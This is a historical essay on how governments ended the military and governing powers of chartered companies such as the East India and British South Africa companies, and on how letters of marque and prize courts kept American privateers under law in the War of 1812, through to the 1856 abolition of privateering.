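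In 1833 Parliament ended the Company's remaining trade. The Company went on governing India for another twenty years, but it now held the territory "in trust for His Majesty". In return for the trading business, its shareholders received a fixed dividend of 10.5 percent, or £630,000 a year, paid from Indian taxes. Parliament could end the dividend by paying £200 for every £100 of stock, or £12 million in all.

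These generous terms help explain why the Company's owners had less to fight for in 1858 than in 1773. Their income no longer depended on trade or on who governed India.

The Company lost most of its remaining patronage in 1853, when Parliament opened the Company's civil service to competitive examination. This time Parliament set no fixed term for Company rule. It would continue only until Parliament should "otherwise provide", so the government could now end it whenever it had the votes.

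### The rebellion of 1857

The rebellion began in May 1857, when sepoys at Meerut mutinied, marched to Delhi and rallied to the Mughal emperor. The revolt spread well beyond the Bengal army in some places. On 2 August 1858, Parliament passed the law that ended Company rule.

Ilbert calls the transfer to the Crown an immediate consequence of the mutiny, and the timing makes that hard to dispute. Without the rebellion, Company rule might have lasted for years, since it cost British taxpayers little and gave ministers the final say. But by 1858 the Company was easy to remove from power, because it no longer traded, it held its territory only in trust for the Crown, and the Board of Control could overrule it on military policy. The Board had held that power since 1784, so the government shared responsibility for the army that mutinied.

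Parliament took over the Company's army after a large part of it had mutinied and British rule in northern India had nearly collapsed. The army's strength does not explain this timing, since Parliament had left the Company in charge in the 1820s, when the army was near its largest. This is awkward for anyone who cites the Company as a precedent, because the state tolerated a very powerful private force for decades and ended the arrangement when the force failed.

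*An Act for the better Government of India*, from the UK Parliament, transferred the Company's territory, money, stores and contracts to the Crown. A new minister, the secretary of state for India, took over the powers of the directors and the Board of Control. He had a council of fifteen, and the Company's directors elected seven of its first members from among themselves and former directors. The staff of the Company's London offices went to work for him. Officials in India who had made appointments before 1858 continued to make them.

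In a farewell address, quoted in *History of the Indian Navy*, the Company assured the Queen that she would have "no servants abler, none more devoted" than the people it had trained. The Company rightly expected her to keep them, because the government had nobody else who could have run India.

### The soldiers and the "White Mutiny"

Parliament transferred the Company's soldiers by declaring that they now served the Queen. On paper, they kept their pay, pensions and promotion rights, and still could not be sent outside the territory where they had agreed to serve.

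On 1 November 1858 the governor-general, Lord Canning, read out the Queen's proclamation of Crown rule at Allahabad. Four regiments of the Company's European cavalry were present, and he congratulated them on joining the royal forces. Brereton, in *The White Mutiny*, points out that this was premature, because a royal commission was still discussing the terms on which the European units would transfer. The men had enlisted with the Company, and many objected that the government had handed them over without their consent. Their protests in 1859 and 1860 became known as the White Mutiny.

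Stanley, in *White mutiny*, a doctoral thesis on the Company's European regiments in Bengal, traces the protest to the community these men had formed. Their customs and expectations differed from those of the Queen's army, which had wanted to abolish their regiments during the rebellion. They also brought ideas about their rights, and about the treatment of workers, from civilian life in Britain. On this account, the White Mutiny was more like a labour dispute than like the rebellion of 1857. The soldiers objected to the terms of their transfer but did not try to take power.

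The regiments eventually became part of the Queen's army, though some officers and men resisted giving up their old ways. According to *Composition of the British Army after the Mutiny*, a student history project, the government avoided a more serious revolt by letting the men keep some of their former privileges. Parliament could take forts and guns by law, but it needed the cooperation of the people who used them.

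The Indian soldiers had less bargaining power. The same project states that the government kept only 8,000 of the Bengal army's 120,000 sepoys, dismissed even many who had stayed loyal, and then recruited new men. Those figures need a stronger source. The government also raised the proportion of European soldiers, which the directors had blocked under Bentinck.

### What changed for Indians

Crown rule gave Indians some new protections against being taxed for other people's wars. Ministers had to tell Parliament within about three months if they ordered hostilities in India. Except in an emergency, they needed its consent to spend Indian taxes on fighting beyond India's borders. They also had to report to it each year on India's finances and "moral and material progress". Indians did not elect the Parliament to which ministers owed these duties.

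The new civil service examinations were open to all the Queen's natural-born subjects, which nominally included Indians born under British rule. But the Act reserved no place for an Indian on the secretary of state's council. It required most members to have served or lived in India for at least ten years, a condition that suited retired British officials. Parliament reorganized the legislative councils in India in 1861 and provided for new high courts. After that, according to Ilbert, it dealt mostly with matters of detail until the twentieth century.

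Much of daily government did not change in 1858, and the same officials collected the same taxes. Those taxes paid for the army, the Company's old debts and the new minister's salary in London. Indian taxpayers also went on paying the dividend to the Company's shareholders, although the Company no longer governed India.

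## Did other chartered companies end the same way?

None of the other large chartered companies ended quite as the English one did. Two Dutch companies ran out of money, and two British ones gave up their powers of government for payment. A third British company lost command of its armed men because it had used them to invade a neighbouring state.

### The Dutch companies and the Hudson's Bay Company

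For most of the seventeenth century the Dutch East India Company, founded in 1602, was much stronger than its English rival. By 1650 it had 150 ships and 15,000 men, according to Colley's article in the London Review of Books. By the late eighteenth century its governor in Batavia, now Jakarta, ruled more people than lived in the Netherlands (Phillips and Sharman, 2020, *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*). For most of the eighteenth century the company spent more on administering its territory than it earned from trade, and it was insolvent when the Dutch state took it over in the 1790s. After the Napoleonic Wars the Dutch government ran the territories directly, as colonies.

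The Dutch West India Company, founded in 1621, relied on the state for money and military help from early on. In 1630 it began a conquest that gave it half of Brazil, but the Portuguese had won the land back by 1653. The fighting cost more than the company's total profits. It raised new capital in 1674 and went into the Atlantic slave trade. The Dutch wound it up in 1792, and its territories also passed to the state.

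The Hudson's Bay Company, chartered in 1670, traded furs in what is now Canada. It had the right to raise armies and fleets and to make war on indigenous peoples, but it seldom needed to. It had only sixty agents in the 1670s and depended on Cree and other indigenous hunters for its pelts. By the 1860s it claimed a twelfth of the world's land. Only about 13,000 white settlers lived there, because the company had discouraged settlement. After the American Civil War, politicians in London and Canada feared that the United States would move in. In 1870 the company gave up its right to govern in return for payment, and the land went to Canada. The company kept its business and was still trading when Phillips and Sharman wrote in 2020.

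Here the government acted because the company was too weak. A company with garrisons along the American border might have kept its charter longer.

### New charters for Africa

In the 1880s Britain again began chartering companies with powers of government. Galbraith (1970), in *Rhodesian History*, explains that ministers wanted to compete with Germany and France for African territory, but Parliament would not pay for it. A company could take the land at its own expense.

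The Royal Niger Company, led by George Goldie, had its own constabulary in West Africa. Galbraith judges that ministers hoped for expansion at little cost or responsibility to themselves, and that Goldie largely delivered it. But the company's police were too weak to resist a serious French challenge on its borders. Britain ended the charter in 1900, compensated the company and governed the territory itself. The company continued as a trading firm.

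The British South Africa Company, chartered in 1889, had a much more troubled history. It governed the land north of the Transvaal that became Rhodesia. Its managing director, Cecil Rhodes, had made a fortune in diamonds, and from 1890 he was also prime minister of the Cape Colony. The charter gave the government controls over the company, but Galbraith (1974) finds in *Crown and Charter* that ministers were unwilling to use them because taking responsibility might cost money and Rhodes increasingly intimidated them. At the government's request, three aristocrats joined the board to represent the public interest, but only Albert Grey took an active part.

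Rhodes in turn left most decisions in Rhodesia to its administrator, Leander Starr Jameson, once telling him that he himself had "nothing to do but merely say 'yes'". In 1893 Jameson started a war with the Ndebele kingdom without specific instructions and won it easily, and Rhodes praised him afterwards. Because the company was short of cash, it rewarded its supporters with land. It assigned 600,000 acres to Sir John Willoughby, who later commanded Jameson's raiders. By Rhodes's figures, that was as much land as the territory's half a million Africans cultivated.

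### The Jameson Raid

The Transvaal, officially the South African Republic, was an independent state run by Boers, the descendants of mainly Dutch settlers. It had rich gold mines around Johannesburg, where many of the miners and merchants were British immigrants. They paid most of the taxes but had little say in government. Rhodes planned an uprising in the city, and the company's police were to ride in to support it.

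The company first had to get its police to the border. In August 1895 it asked to station some of them in the Bechuanaland Protectorate, now Botswana, to guard a railway. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, did not agree. He later explained that he objected to armed men there who were not under the Crown's exclusive control, in a despatch printed in the London Gazette in February 1896. In the autumn of 1895, though, he agreed to let the company administer most of the Protectorate outside the land reserved for three chiefs. The Crown no longer needed its own border police, so he allowed Jameson to recruit from them, and Jameson took at least 120. The company had also obtained a camp site near the Transvaal border from a minor chief.

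Jameson mustered just over 500 men, about a third of the number he wanted, according to the South African Military History Society. When some asked whether they would be fighting under the Queen's orders, their officers replied that they would be fighting for the supremacy of the British flag, and a considerable number refused to go. Fitzpatrick, in *The Invasion*, puts the number who set out at 480.

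The plotters in Johannesburg were not ready, and on 26 December Rhodes's brother Frank telegraphed that it was "absolutely necessary to postpone flotation", a share-issue term used as code for the rising. Jameson crossed the border anyway on 29 December.

Sir Hercules Robinson, the British high commissioner in Cape Town, sent Jameson a written order to return by messenger, which reached him about halfway to Johannesburg. Jameson replied that he would attend to it, and rode on. He told a second messenger that he was short of food and had to keep going, so Chamberlain authorized spending on food and forage to remove that excuse. On 1 January Chamberlain instructed Robinson to announce in the newspapers that the government, Robinson and Rhodes all repudiated the raid.

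Jameson and his men were already prisoners when Robinson reached Pretoria, the Transvaal capital. Between 8,000 and 12,000 Boers had surrounded Johannesburg, and its people gave up their weapons. President Paul Kruger handed the raiders over to Britain, where their leaders were to stand trial.

The raid had by then become an international crisis. The German emperor Wilhelm II sent Kruger a telegram of congratulation, which caused outrage in Britain. Chamberlain responded by insisting that Britain controlled the republic's foreign relations. According to a question in Hansard, the Cape minister Sir James Sivewright warned that the Boer republics would never be friendly with Britain or its colonies while a chartered company governed on their border. Rhodes lost the premiership of the Cape. Cartwright, in *Jameson Raid*, argues that the suspicion the raid caused on both sides eventually led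 to the Boer War of 1899 to 1902.

Sources disagree about how much Chamberlain knew. In his despatch he said he had no reason to expect an invasion and had found the idea almost incredible when it was suggested to him on 29 December. South African History Online states that he helped plan the raid. He was defending himself in the despatch, and he had personally approved the transfer of land and police that made the raid possible, though he could have done so for the administrative reasons he gave. If he was involved, the government used a private force that it could disown; if he was not, it had lost control of a company it had chartered six years earlier. In either case, Jameson ignored two attempts to call him back and continued until the Boers stopped him.

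### What London took and what the company kept

Chamberlain put the company's police under imperial control but let the company keep governing. According to Hansard, he told the Commons in March 1896 that the imperial government would maintain the force, Sir Richard Martin would command it and the company would pay for it. He later extended imperial control to the company's police north of the Zambezi. He also abandoned the plan to let the company administer part of Bechuanaland.

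This arrangement lasted thirteen years. According to a 1915 Colonial Office paper held by the Public Record Office, in 1909, at the company's request, the government merged the military police in Southern Rhodesia with the civil police and let the company direct the combined force in ordinary times. The high commissioner would take command again if the force went on active service. The company paid for the police throughout, except for the commandant's salary, which Parliament had agreed to cover and which the company took over paying in 1913.

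The company therefore lost the power to start a war, but it kept a police force and still had to pay for it. It also kept what The Spectator's *Mr. Chamberlain's Despatch* called its "vast and undefined executive and legislative authority". When Southern Rhodesia got a legislative council in 1898, the company nominated five of the members and settlers elected four. The company's administrator presided and could veto any law, while a British commissioner attended without a vote.

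Company government ended in Southern Rhodesia in 1923, twenty-seven years after the raid, when the territory became a self-governing colony. It ended in Northern Rhodesia in 1924, when Britain took over. The company survived as a business and was still advertising its royal charter in a souvenir catalogue in 1936.

### Why company-states appeared and disappeared

Phillips and Sharman argue that European rulers around 1600 wanted the profits of long-distance trade but lacked the money and officials to pursue them. These rulers were already used to sharing power with towns, guilds and religious orders, so they could grant a company the right to make war without inventing a new principle.

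The successful companies were good at controlling costs and people. Their own soldiers protected them more cheaply and reliably than hired protection would have. Investors left their money in the companies instead of withdrawing it after each voyage, so one lost ship did not ruin them. The companies also tried to keep distant employees loyal. The English company let its staff trade for their own profit, and the Hudson's Bay Company paid bonuses, searched ships and intercepted private letters.

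Phillips and Sharman test this against ventures that failed. In Portuguese Asia, the Crown ran the trade itself through officials on three-year terms, who diverted much of the revenue to themselves and left the king to pay for defence. The French, Danish and Portuguese kings then tried to copy the company-states, but would not give up control. The Portuguese king used the threat of the Inquisition to make converts from Judaism invest in his Brazil Company, which paid a single dividend. These comparisons are the strongest part of the argument because investors in the failed ventures, unlike those in the successful ones, had little power over how the king used their money.

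On this account, the companies declined because their costs rose and their usefulness fell. From the mid-eighteenth century they governed more territory and were drawn into larger wars, and the taxes they collected did not cover the expense. Meanwhile, European states became better at ruling from a distance, using salaried officials recruited by examination. They also suppressed pirates, so merchants had less need for their own armed forces.

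The explanation fits the Dutch companies well but Africa less well. Britain was far more capable of governing overseas in the 1880s than in 1600, yet it still handed the job to companies. Galbraith's explanation, that Parliament would not pay, works better for Africa. Phillips and Sharman reply that the revived companies were failures, and describe the South Africa Company as loss-making. The company was a poor investment, but it gave the British government a large territory and paid for the police there. Phillips and Sharman also leave the Royal Niger Company, the best counterexample, off their list of failures.

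Reviewers have raised other objections, mostly to *Outsourcing Empire*, the book in which Phillips and Sharman developed the argument. Colley sees a tension between the importance they claim for company-states and their own evidence that many were weak. In 1727, for example, the African kingdom of Dahomey easily expelled England's Royal African Company from its fort at Whydah. She also finds the book too focused on Europe's maritime empires. A reviewer in the Asian Review of Books remarks that the thesis seems self-evident once stated.

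Krause objects that the book relies entirely on secondary literature and puts the pursuit of power ahead of profit. The second objection does not apply to the article, in which Phillips and Sharman call profit the companies' "overriding goal". Krause also argues that the companies legally acted only on behalf of European sovereigns, however independently they behaved. If so, a government that ended a company's rule was withdrawing powers it had lent, which is a much smaller step than seizing a private firm's property.

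### Seizures, rescues, purchases and failures

| Company | Armed strength | Source of income | Trigger for the end | Compensation | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English East India | About 250,000 soldiers in the 1820s, including royal regiments | Trade, then Indian taxes | Mutiny of 1857 | Dividend continued | A shell, dissolved in 1874 |
| Dutch East India | 150 ships and 15,000 men in 1650 | Asian trade, later also taxes | Insolvency | State took on its debts | Dutch colonies |
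| Hudson's Bay | Legal right to raise forces, little used | Furs | Fear of American expansion | Payment in 1870 | An ordinary trading firm |
| Royal Niger | Its own constabulary | Trade on the Niger | Rivalry with France | Payment in 1900 | An ordinary trading firm |
| British South Africa | About 500 men in the raid | Shares, land and mining grants, Rhodes's money | The raid ended its military command; its government lasted until 1923–24 | None for the loss of command; a settlement in the 1920s | A commercial company |

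Two of the six companies, counting the Dutch West India Company, were commercial failures, and both were Dutch. The Hudson's Bay and Niger cases were purchases, but not ordinary sales, because the government could withdraw the charter if the owners refused its terms. The only clear rescue was Parliament's 1773 loan to the English East India Company, which left the company in charge of Bengal.

The remaining two cases were seizures by the state, and both were incomplete. In 1858 Britain took the English company's army and territory but protected its shareholders' income. In 1896 it took command of the South Africa Company's police, but the company kept its property, continued to govern and still had to pay for the force. A longer list would include more commercial failures, among them short-lived ventures such as the German New Guinea Company (1885–1899).

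No government in the six cases stepped in simply because a company's forces had grown too strong. The South Africa Company comes closest, since London acted against it for being dangerous, but the danger came from whom its 500 men attacked rather than how strong they were. The Dutch East India Company had been a much greater military power, and the Dutch state left it in private hands until it could no longer cover its costs.

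## How did letters of marque keep private warships under law?

The state controlled private warships mainly through the rule that a privateer could not lawfully sell what it captured until a court approved. Privateer captains spent months out of their government's reach, much as the East India Company's governors did, but the Company could collect taxes in Bengal whatever London thought of its conduct.

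Letters of marque began as a remedy for merchants whom foreigners had robbed or refused to pay. *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?* (Leeson and Nowrasteh, 2011) dates the practice to the twelfth century, and Ross's *The Provision of Naval Defense in the Early American Republic* traces it to the Italian city-states. There was no international court, so a wronged merchant asked his own ruler for permission to take goods in return. This was the "reprisal" in the full name, "letter of marque and reprisal". Over the following centuries, the letters became a way for governments with small navies to attack an enemy's shipping in wartime. The British government took a share of the captures until 1708, when it gave this up to attract more privateers.

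### The voyage of the Comet

American privateering reached its peak in the War of 1812 against Britain. Congress declared war on 18 June, and eight days later it set out the rules for privateers in *An Act concerning Letters of Marque, Prizes, and Prize Goods*. One of the first ships to sail was the Comet, a Baltimore schooner owned by a group of wealthy investors.

Applicants for a commission had to state the ship's name, tonnage and armament, the owners' names and addresses, and the planned size of the crew. One surviving application, transcribed in *Price of Baltimore*, lists five merchants as owners of a 235-ton ship with six guns and 30 men. The Comet was smaller but carried twelve guns and a crew of 110, according to Pride of Baltimore's *Thomas Boyle and Comet* (2017).

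The owners and the captain then gave a bond, a promise to pay the government $5,000, or $10,000 for a ship with more than 150 men, if they broke its conditions. Two guarantors with no stake in the ship had to back it. The bond required everyone aboard to obey American laws, treaties and the president's instructions. The owners also had to pay for any unlawful damage and hand back the commission if the president revoked it, which he could do at any time.

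A commission authorized a particular ship. The Comet, for example, got its commission on 29 June (Tabarrok and Nowrasteh 2015, *Privateers! Their History and Future*). *American Letter of Marque, 1812*, which Madison issued to the Prince de Neufchatel, gives the ship's tonnage and names its owners. A commission also protected the crew, because an enemy who captured them had to treat them as captured naval sailors, not pirates.

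Captains received written orders with their commission. In *Instructions For the Private Armed Vessels of the United States*, Monroe told them to respect neutral ships, treat enemy crews with "justice and humanity", and stay at least three miles from the coast of any country at peace with both sides. They also had to send the master and all the papers of each captured ship to the court.

The government could change these orders during the war. On 28 August 1812 Monroe told privateers not to interfere with American-owned ships bringing British goods to the United States, which took away some valuable targets. In *The Thomas Gibbons* (1814), the Supreme Court held that Congress had given the president full authority to issue the order.

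The Comet left Baltimore on 12 July under Captain Thomas Boyle and took its first prize two weeks later. In mid-August it caught the Hopewell, a British ship of 346 tons on its way from Surinam to London with sugar, molasses, cotton, coffee and cocoa. The British ship had been sailing with five others for protection but had lost them two days earlier, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers* (2007). The Hopewell had 14 guns, two more than the Comet, but only 25 men.

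A privateer captain usually put some of his own men aboard a captured ship, or prize, to sail it to a friendly port. Nobody could unload or sell the cargo before a court had ruled on the capture. The privateer had to prove that an enemy owned the ship, and the judge relied on the ship's papers and the testimony of its captured officers and crew. If the judge approved the capture, which lawyers called condemning the prize, the ship and cargo went to auction. From January 1813, Congress required a federal marshal to hold the auction within sixty days, under *An Act in addition to the act concerning letters of marque*.

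When Boyle returned to an American port, he had to give the customs collector a sworn journal of the voyage that recorded every prize, every ship he had met, and anything he had learned about the enemy's forces. Customs officers counted the men and guns, and the ship could not leave again without a certificate that they matched the commission. A captain who falsified his journal or refused to produce it could lose his commission and owed a fine of $1,000, half of which went to the informer.

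### What the owners, the crew and the state received

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh report two payments from the Hopewell. An able seaman with two shares received $210.78, or about seven months' pay in other work, and Boyle received $1,686.24 for his sixteen shares. Each share therefore paid $105.39. Boyle and his crew had 270 shares, including a few that he could award for good conduct, so their part of the proceeds was about $28,500.

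The rest has to be estimated. Owners typically took half of what was left after costs, while duties, taxes and auctioneers typically absorbed half of a prize's value. Applied to the Hopewell, those proportions give the following division:

| Recipient | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Captain and crew | $28,455 | 270 shares at $105.39 |
| Owners | About $28,500 | An equal half |
| Duties, taxes and auctioneers | About $57,000 | Half of the sale value |
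| Total sale value | About $114,000 | Sum of the above |

Pride of Baltimore quotes a newspaper report that valued the four prizes from this cruise at $400,000. That is an average of $100,000 each, so the estimate for the Hopewell is about the right size.

Leeson and Nowrasteh report that customs duties took 30 to 40 percent of a prize's value in some cases. At those rates, the government would have collected between $34,000 and $46,000 on the Hopewell, more than the owners got, though it had not paid for the privateer or its crew. Congress also set aside 2 percent of the net prize money for wounded privateersmen and for the widows and orphans of those killed, which would have been a little over $1,000 for the Hopewell.

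The Comet's owners received an estimated $220,000 over the whole war, an excellent return when a typical privateer cost about $25,000 to fit out. But the Comet was one of the lucky ships. British warships captured eleven Baltimore privateers, and another eight sank or ran aground, according to Pride of Baltimore's *Prizes, Profits and Risks* (2017). The Price, the ship with five merchant owners, took a single prize in April 1813. Ten days later the British captured the Price and retook the prize.

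### Why a captain had reason to obey

The $5,000 bond alone was a fairly weak deterrent. It was less than a fifth of what the owners probably made from the Hopewell, so an unscrupulous owner could have treated it as a business expense. The bond may have been more useful before the voyage, because the two guarantors risked their own money for no share of the profits and so had good reason to refuse owners they did not trust.

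The court had much more power over the money. If Boyle had seized a neutral ship without good reason, the judge would have returned it and could have ordered damages. Congress made the owners, the captain and the privateer itself liable for the damages. The owners could have lost the bond and a $25,000 ship, slightly more than they made from the Hopewell, and still have owed money. Boyle would have earned nothing from the capture and might have owed damages himself.

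Judges did rule against privateers. An American court rejected the first two prizes of the War of 1812 because the British captains could not have known that it had begun. In a British case from 1805, the crew of the privateer Minerva had left Spanish prisoners on an uninhabited island near the mouth of the Mississippi. Leeson and Nowrasteh report that when the crew later captured another ship, the Anna, the judge, Sir William Scott, refused to condemn it as a prize because of how they had treated the Spanish prisoners.

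Judges could examine only the prizes that reached them, and fewer than a third of American prize crews made it to port in the War of 1812. The British captured many of the others. But a captain could not know which prizes would arrive, so he had a reason to handle all of them properly.

A privateer could also avoid the journey by ransoming the ship. The captured captain signed a promise that his owners would pay an agreed sum, and the privateer let him go, sometimes keeping an officer as a hostage. Boyle ransomed at least four ships, for $5,000 each. Ransom was safer for both crews and let the privateer stay at sea. It was a worse result for the American government, because the enemy kept the ship, the cargo and the sailors.

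### How much damage did privateers do?

The usual figures for the war, 515 American privateers and about 1,450 captured ships, are uncertain. Ross cites two other counts. The historian Wade Dudley traced what happened to 1,444 American prizes, but thought his list might be missing 1,000 to 1,500 more. N. A. M. Rodger used records from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, to estimate that the United States captured 1,175 ships, including those taken by the navy.

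Britain had about 20,600 merchant ships in 1812, so Rodger's figure is just under 6 percent of them. Dudley's estimates of British losses range from 6.3 to 25.8 percent, and Ross thinks the low end is more likely.

The lower estimates cast doubt on the argument by Jerome Garitee, a historian of the Baltimore privateers, that these losses helped persuade Britain to make peace. According to Rodger, Britain had lost between 2 and 6 percent of its merchant ships each year during its long wars with France. A further 6 percent over two and a half years would have hurt shipowners and insurers, but they had lived with losses on that scale for most of two decades.

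Privateers still made up a large part of American sea power. Dudley counts 16 US Navy ships in July 1812, against 98 British warships in the Americas and 555 elsewhere. Ross divides naval work into four tasks: supporting an invasion, defending against one, protecting one's own trade and damaging the enemy's. A navy could do all four, but privateers generally did only the last, because it was the only one that paid.

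He tests this on three conflicts. In an undeclared war with France from 1798 to 1800, Congress authorized privateers, but they captured no French ships because Britain had already greatly reduced France's merchant fleet. The Barbary states of North Africa, whose pirates attacked American ships, also lacked large merchant fleets. In both conflicts the United States had to rely on its navy. It faced an enemy with thousands of merchant ships only in the War of 1812. Three conflicts are a small sample, and the enemies also differed in naval strength, but the French case is hard to explain except by the shortage of merchant ships to capture.

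Ross's monthly figures for the War of 1812 are less conclusive. The number of prizes started high, fell until 1814 and rose again in 1815, after neutral European ports began admitting American prizes and Britain reduced its navy. New commissions in Baltimore peaked in July 1812 and rose again in the winters, when bad weather made it hard for British warships to hold their positions off the coast.

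Ross takes both patterns as signs that shipowners followed profits. The winter increases support this view well. The July peak is weaker evidence, because owners who had prepared for war, as the Comet's had, would have applied in the first weeks anyway. The prize counts also leave out ransoms, sale prices and voyage costs, and the commissions come from a single port.

### Why a privateer could not be sent on a mission

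The president could forbid certain captures or revoke a commission, but Congress did not require privateers to go anywhere or fight anyone. The owners chose the route. In January 1815, for example, the owners of the Saranac told their captain to cruise for ten days east of Bermuda and twenty days off Barbados, then head for Madeira if he still had enough men to crew captured ships.

Privateers had no reason to escort convoys, blockade ports or fight warships unless someone paid them. A convoy escort spent weeks beside slow merchant ships and succeeded if nothing happened. A ship on blockade duty waited outside a port, and one that fought a warship risked destruction for little or no cargo. Congress offered $20 for each person aboard an enemy warship that a privateer of equal or lesser strength destroyed. In 1813 it added $25 for each prisoner a privateer brought in, but neither payment came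 close to the value of a ship full of sugar.

In theory, the government could have offered larger payments for other work. Ross answers this with the economist Alexander Tabarrok's comparison of privateering to piecework. A government can count captured ships and pay for each one, but it cannot easily count the attacks an escort prevented or set a fair price for them. For such work, it is simpler to pay a naval crew wages and tell them what to do.

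Naval officers sometimes disobeyed orders. In 1813 Captain Philip Broke weakened the British blockade of Boston, against orders, to lure an American frigate into a duel. William Henry Allen, who commanded the USS Argus, tried to keep his prizes although the secretary of the navy had ordered him to destroy them. A privateer captain, by contrast, was within his rights to ignore an unprotected convoy of American merchant ships.

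Privateering also made the navy's own work harder. Privateers needed large crews, which drove up the cost of hiring sailors for public warships.

### Neutral ships, and captains with foreign commissions

Attacks on neutral ships were a constant problem, partly because merchant captains of all nations carried false flags and papers. Courts allowed for this, so a privateer that made an honest mistake lost only the prize. If the privateer had been careless, its owners could owe damages. They could forfeit the bond and the commission if the seizure was deliberate or such mistakes became common. A neutral owner who got everything back might still have lost months of trade.

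Because news travelled slowly, the treaty that ended the War of 1812 allowed privateers to keep taking ships in some remote waters for up to 120 days afterwards. What the ships and crews would do next was a more lasting problem. Spain's American colonies were fighting for independence, and American captains, many from Baltimore, took commissions from the rebels and attacked Spanish and Portuguese ships.

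A captain with a foreign commission had given no bond under the 1812 Act and was not following the American president's instructions. The United States was neutral in these wars, and Congress had prohibited this kind of privateering since 1794. It strengthened the law in 1817 and 1818, but enforcement was poor. *Plaintiffs v. Privateers* (2012), a study of the resulting court cases, cites an 1817 letter in which the Providence customs collector asked his counterpart in Boston whether he took the bonds that the new law provided for. The Boston collector answered that he did not.

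Criminal prosecutions rarely succeeded. In 1818, a piracy case in Baltimore against a privateer commander named Taylor failed, and a New York newspaper accused the judges of dining with him during the proceedings. One prize crew was convicted of murder, but the victim was their own captain, whom they had thrown overboard after getting drunk on the Fourth of July.

Between 1816 and 1822, Spanish and Portuguese consuls had more success with civil suits, which sought the return of captured property rather than the punishment of the captain. In January 1817 Juan Stoughton, the Spanish consul in Boston, was suing for a Spanish merchant ship that had turned up in Massachusetts. He believed the privateer Mangore had captured it. To win, he had to show that the Mangore had broken American neutrality law on that voyage. The Mangore had recently arrived in the Chesapeake, so his colleague in Baltimore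 gathered information about it and hired a lawyer to attend the questioning of crew members.

Suits like this recovered property for its owners, probably in part because a judge could decide them without a jury. In a piracy case, prosecutors had to persuade jurors in ports where privateering had made many people rich. Nine cases of this kind reached the Supreme Court between 1819 and 1825.

The consuls relied on what had made the prize courts effective, which was that a captain still had to bring his captures somewhere to sell them. But they had to find the goods, pay lawyers and prove each case separately, and they could do nothing about cargo a privateer sold in a port outside the United States.

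## Why did states abolish privateering, and what has the United States revived?

European governments abolished privateering in 1856 as part of a deal on wartime trade. The United States refused to join, but it has not commissioned privateers since the War of 1812. In August 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a programme that lets private companies break into the computers of foreign criminal groups. CNN called the companies "cyber privateers". They would work under much closer control than privateer captains did and would get no share of what they seized.

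### The bargain of 1856

Many Americans disliked privateering even when their country depended on it. Crawford, a historian at the US Navy's Naval History and Heritage Command, cites Benjamin Franklin, who commissioned three privateers while he was the American minister in France. In 1782 Franklin argued that privateering became unprofitable once the enemy armed its merchant ships and sailed them in convoys, and that it left a country with more robbers after the war. In 1785 the United States and Prussia promised not to use privateers against each other.

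The promise lasted twelve years. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, the secretary of state, Timothy Pickering, told his negotiator to drop the promise, because a country with few warships had no other good way to hurt an enemy at sea. The Revolutionary War supported his view, since about 700 licensed privateers had fought in it, compared with about 100 navy ships, according to *Privateers*, the history by Tabarrok and Nowrasteh.

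American governments settled on an offer to give up privateers if other countries agreed that navies, too, would leave private property at sea alone. Armies were already supposed to respect civilians' property on land. John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, made this offer to Britain, France and Russia in 1823. France and Russia would not accept without Britain, and the talks with Britain failed.

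During the Crimean War of the 1850s, Britain and France announced that they would not commission privateers against Russia. Crawford explains that they wanted to keep neutral countries friendly, and feared that Russian privateers might recruit American sailors and operate from American ports. At the peace congress in Paris in 1856, seven governments signed a declaration with four rules:

1. Governments would no longer use privateers.
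2. Enemy goods on a neutral ship were safe from capture, except for contraband, which meant military supplies.
3. Neutral goods on an enemy ship were also safe, with the same exception.
4. A blockade bound neutral ships only if it was effective.

A country had to accept all four rules or none, and forty-five eventually accepted them all. This was a good deal for small trading nations, which gave up privateers they might never have used and gained protection for their merchants when larger powers fought.

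The United States had wanted most of those protections for decades, but was unwilling to give up privateering to get them. President Franklin Pierce argued in 1854 that if the United States and a great naval power both gave up privateers and then went to war, the enemy's navy would capture American merchant ships far faster than the small US Navy could capture the enemy's. The country would then need a large navy, which Pierce considered expensive and a danger to liberty.

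William Marcy, his secretary of state, offered to sign if the other governments extended the first rule to protect private property, except contraband, from navies as well. France, Prussia and several others supported the amendment. Britain resisted it because capturing enemy trade was one of the main uses of its navy. President James Buchanan suspended the negotiations in 1857, partly because the amendment would still have allowed navies to blockade American ports.

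### How the United States gave up privateers without signing

The Civil War briefly reversed the American position. The Confederacy planned to send privateers against Northern shipping, and in 1861 William Seward, Lincoln's secretary of state, offered to sign the declaration without Marcy's amendment. He hoped the other signatories would then treat the Southern states as part of the United States and therefore bound by the ban. Britain agreed to let the United States join, but said this would have no bearing on the war. The foreign secretary, Earl Russell, explained that the Confederacy had not signed and was free to use privateers. Seward withdrew the offer.

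The ban was still not secure at the end of the century. When the United States declared war on Spain in April 1898, the New York Times ran the front-page headline "Spain to Use Privateers", as Scott Wagner notes in an essay on that war.

In 1907 a peace conference at The Hague agreed that any merchant ship converted into a warship must be under the direct authority of the state, with a commissioned officer in command and a crew under naval discipline. Nearly every other naval power accepted this, but the United States again refused because the conference had not protected private property from navies. Of the forty-four countries present, twenty-one voted for the American proposal to do so and eleven, including Britain, France, Japan and Russia, voted against it.

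The United States abandoned the principle on 7 December 1941, when it ordered its submarines to attack all Japanese shipping, including fishing boats. After that it had no reason to keep refusing to give up privateering. In 1961 it ratified a United Nations convention that defined a warship in much the same terms as the Hague agreement, which Crawford treats as implicitly giving up privateering. Congress could still bring privateers back, because a new law authorizing them would override the treaty in American courts.

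### Which explanation fits the evidence?

Pierce suspected that abolition suited countries with large navies, and Britain's conduct supports him. Britain had an enormous merchant fleet for privateers to attack, and from the 1820s to 1907 it opposed American proposals to restrict capture by navies. But it made a concession in 1856 when it stopped taking enemy goods from neutral ships. British interest also can't explain why so many countries with small navies signed. The protection for neutral trade is a better explanation, because those countries could get it only by giving up privateers.

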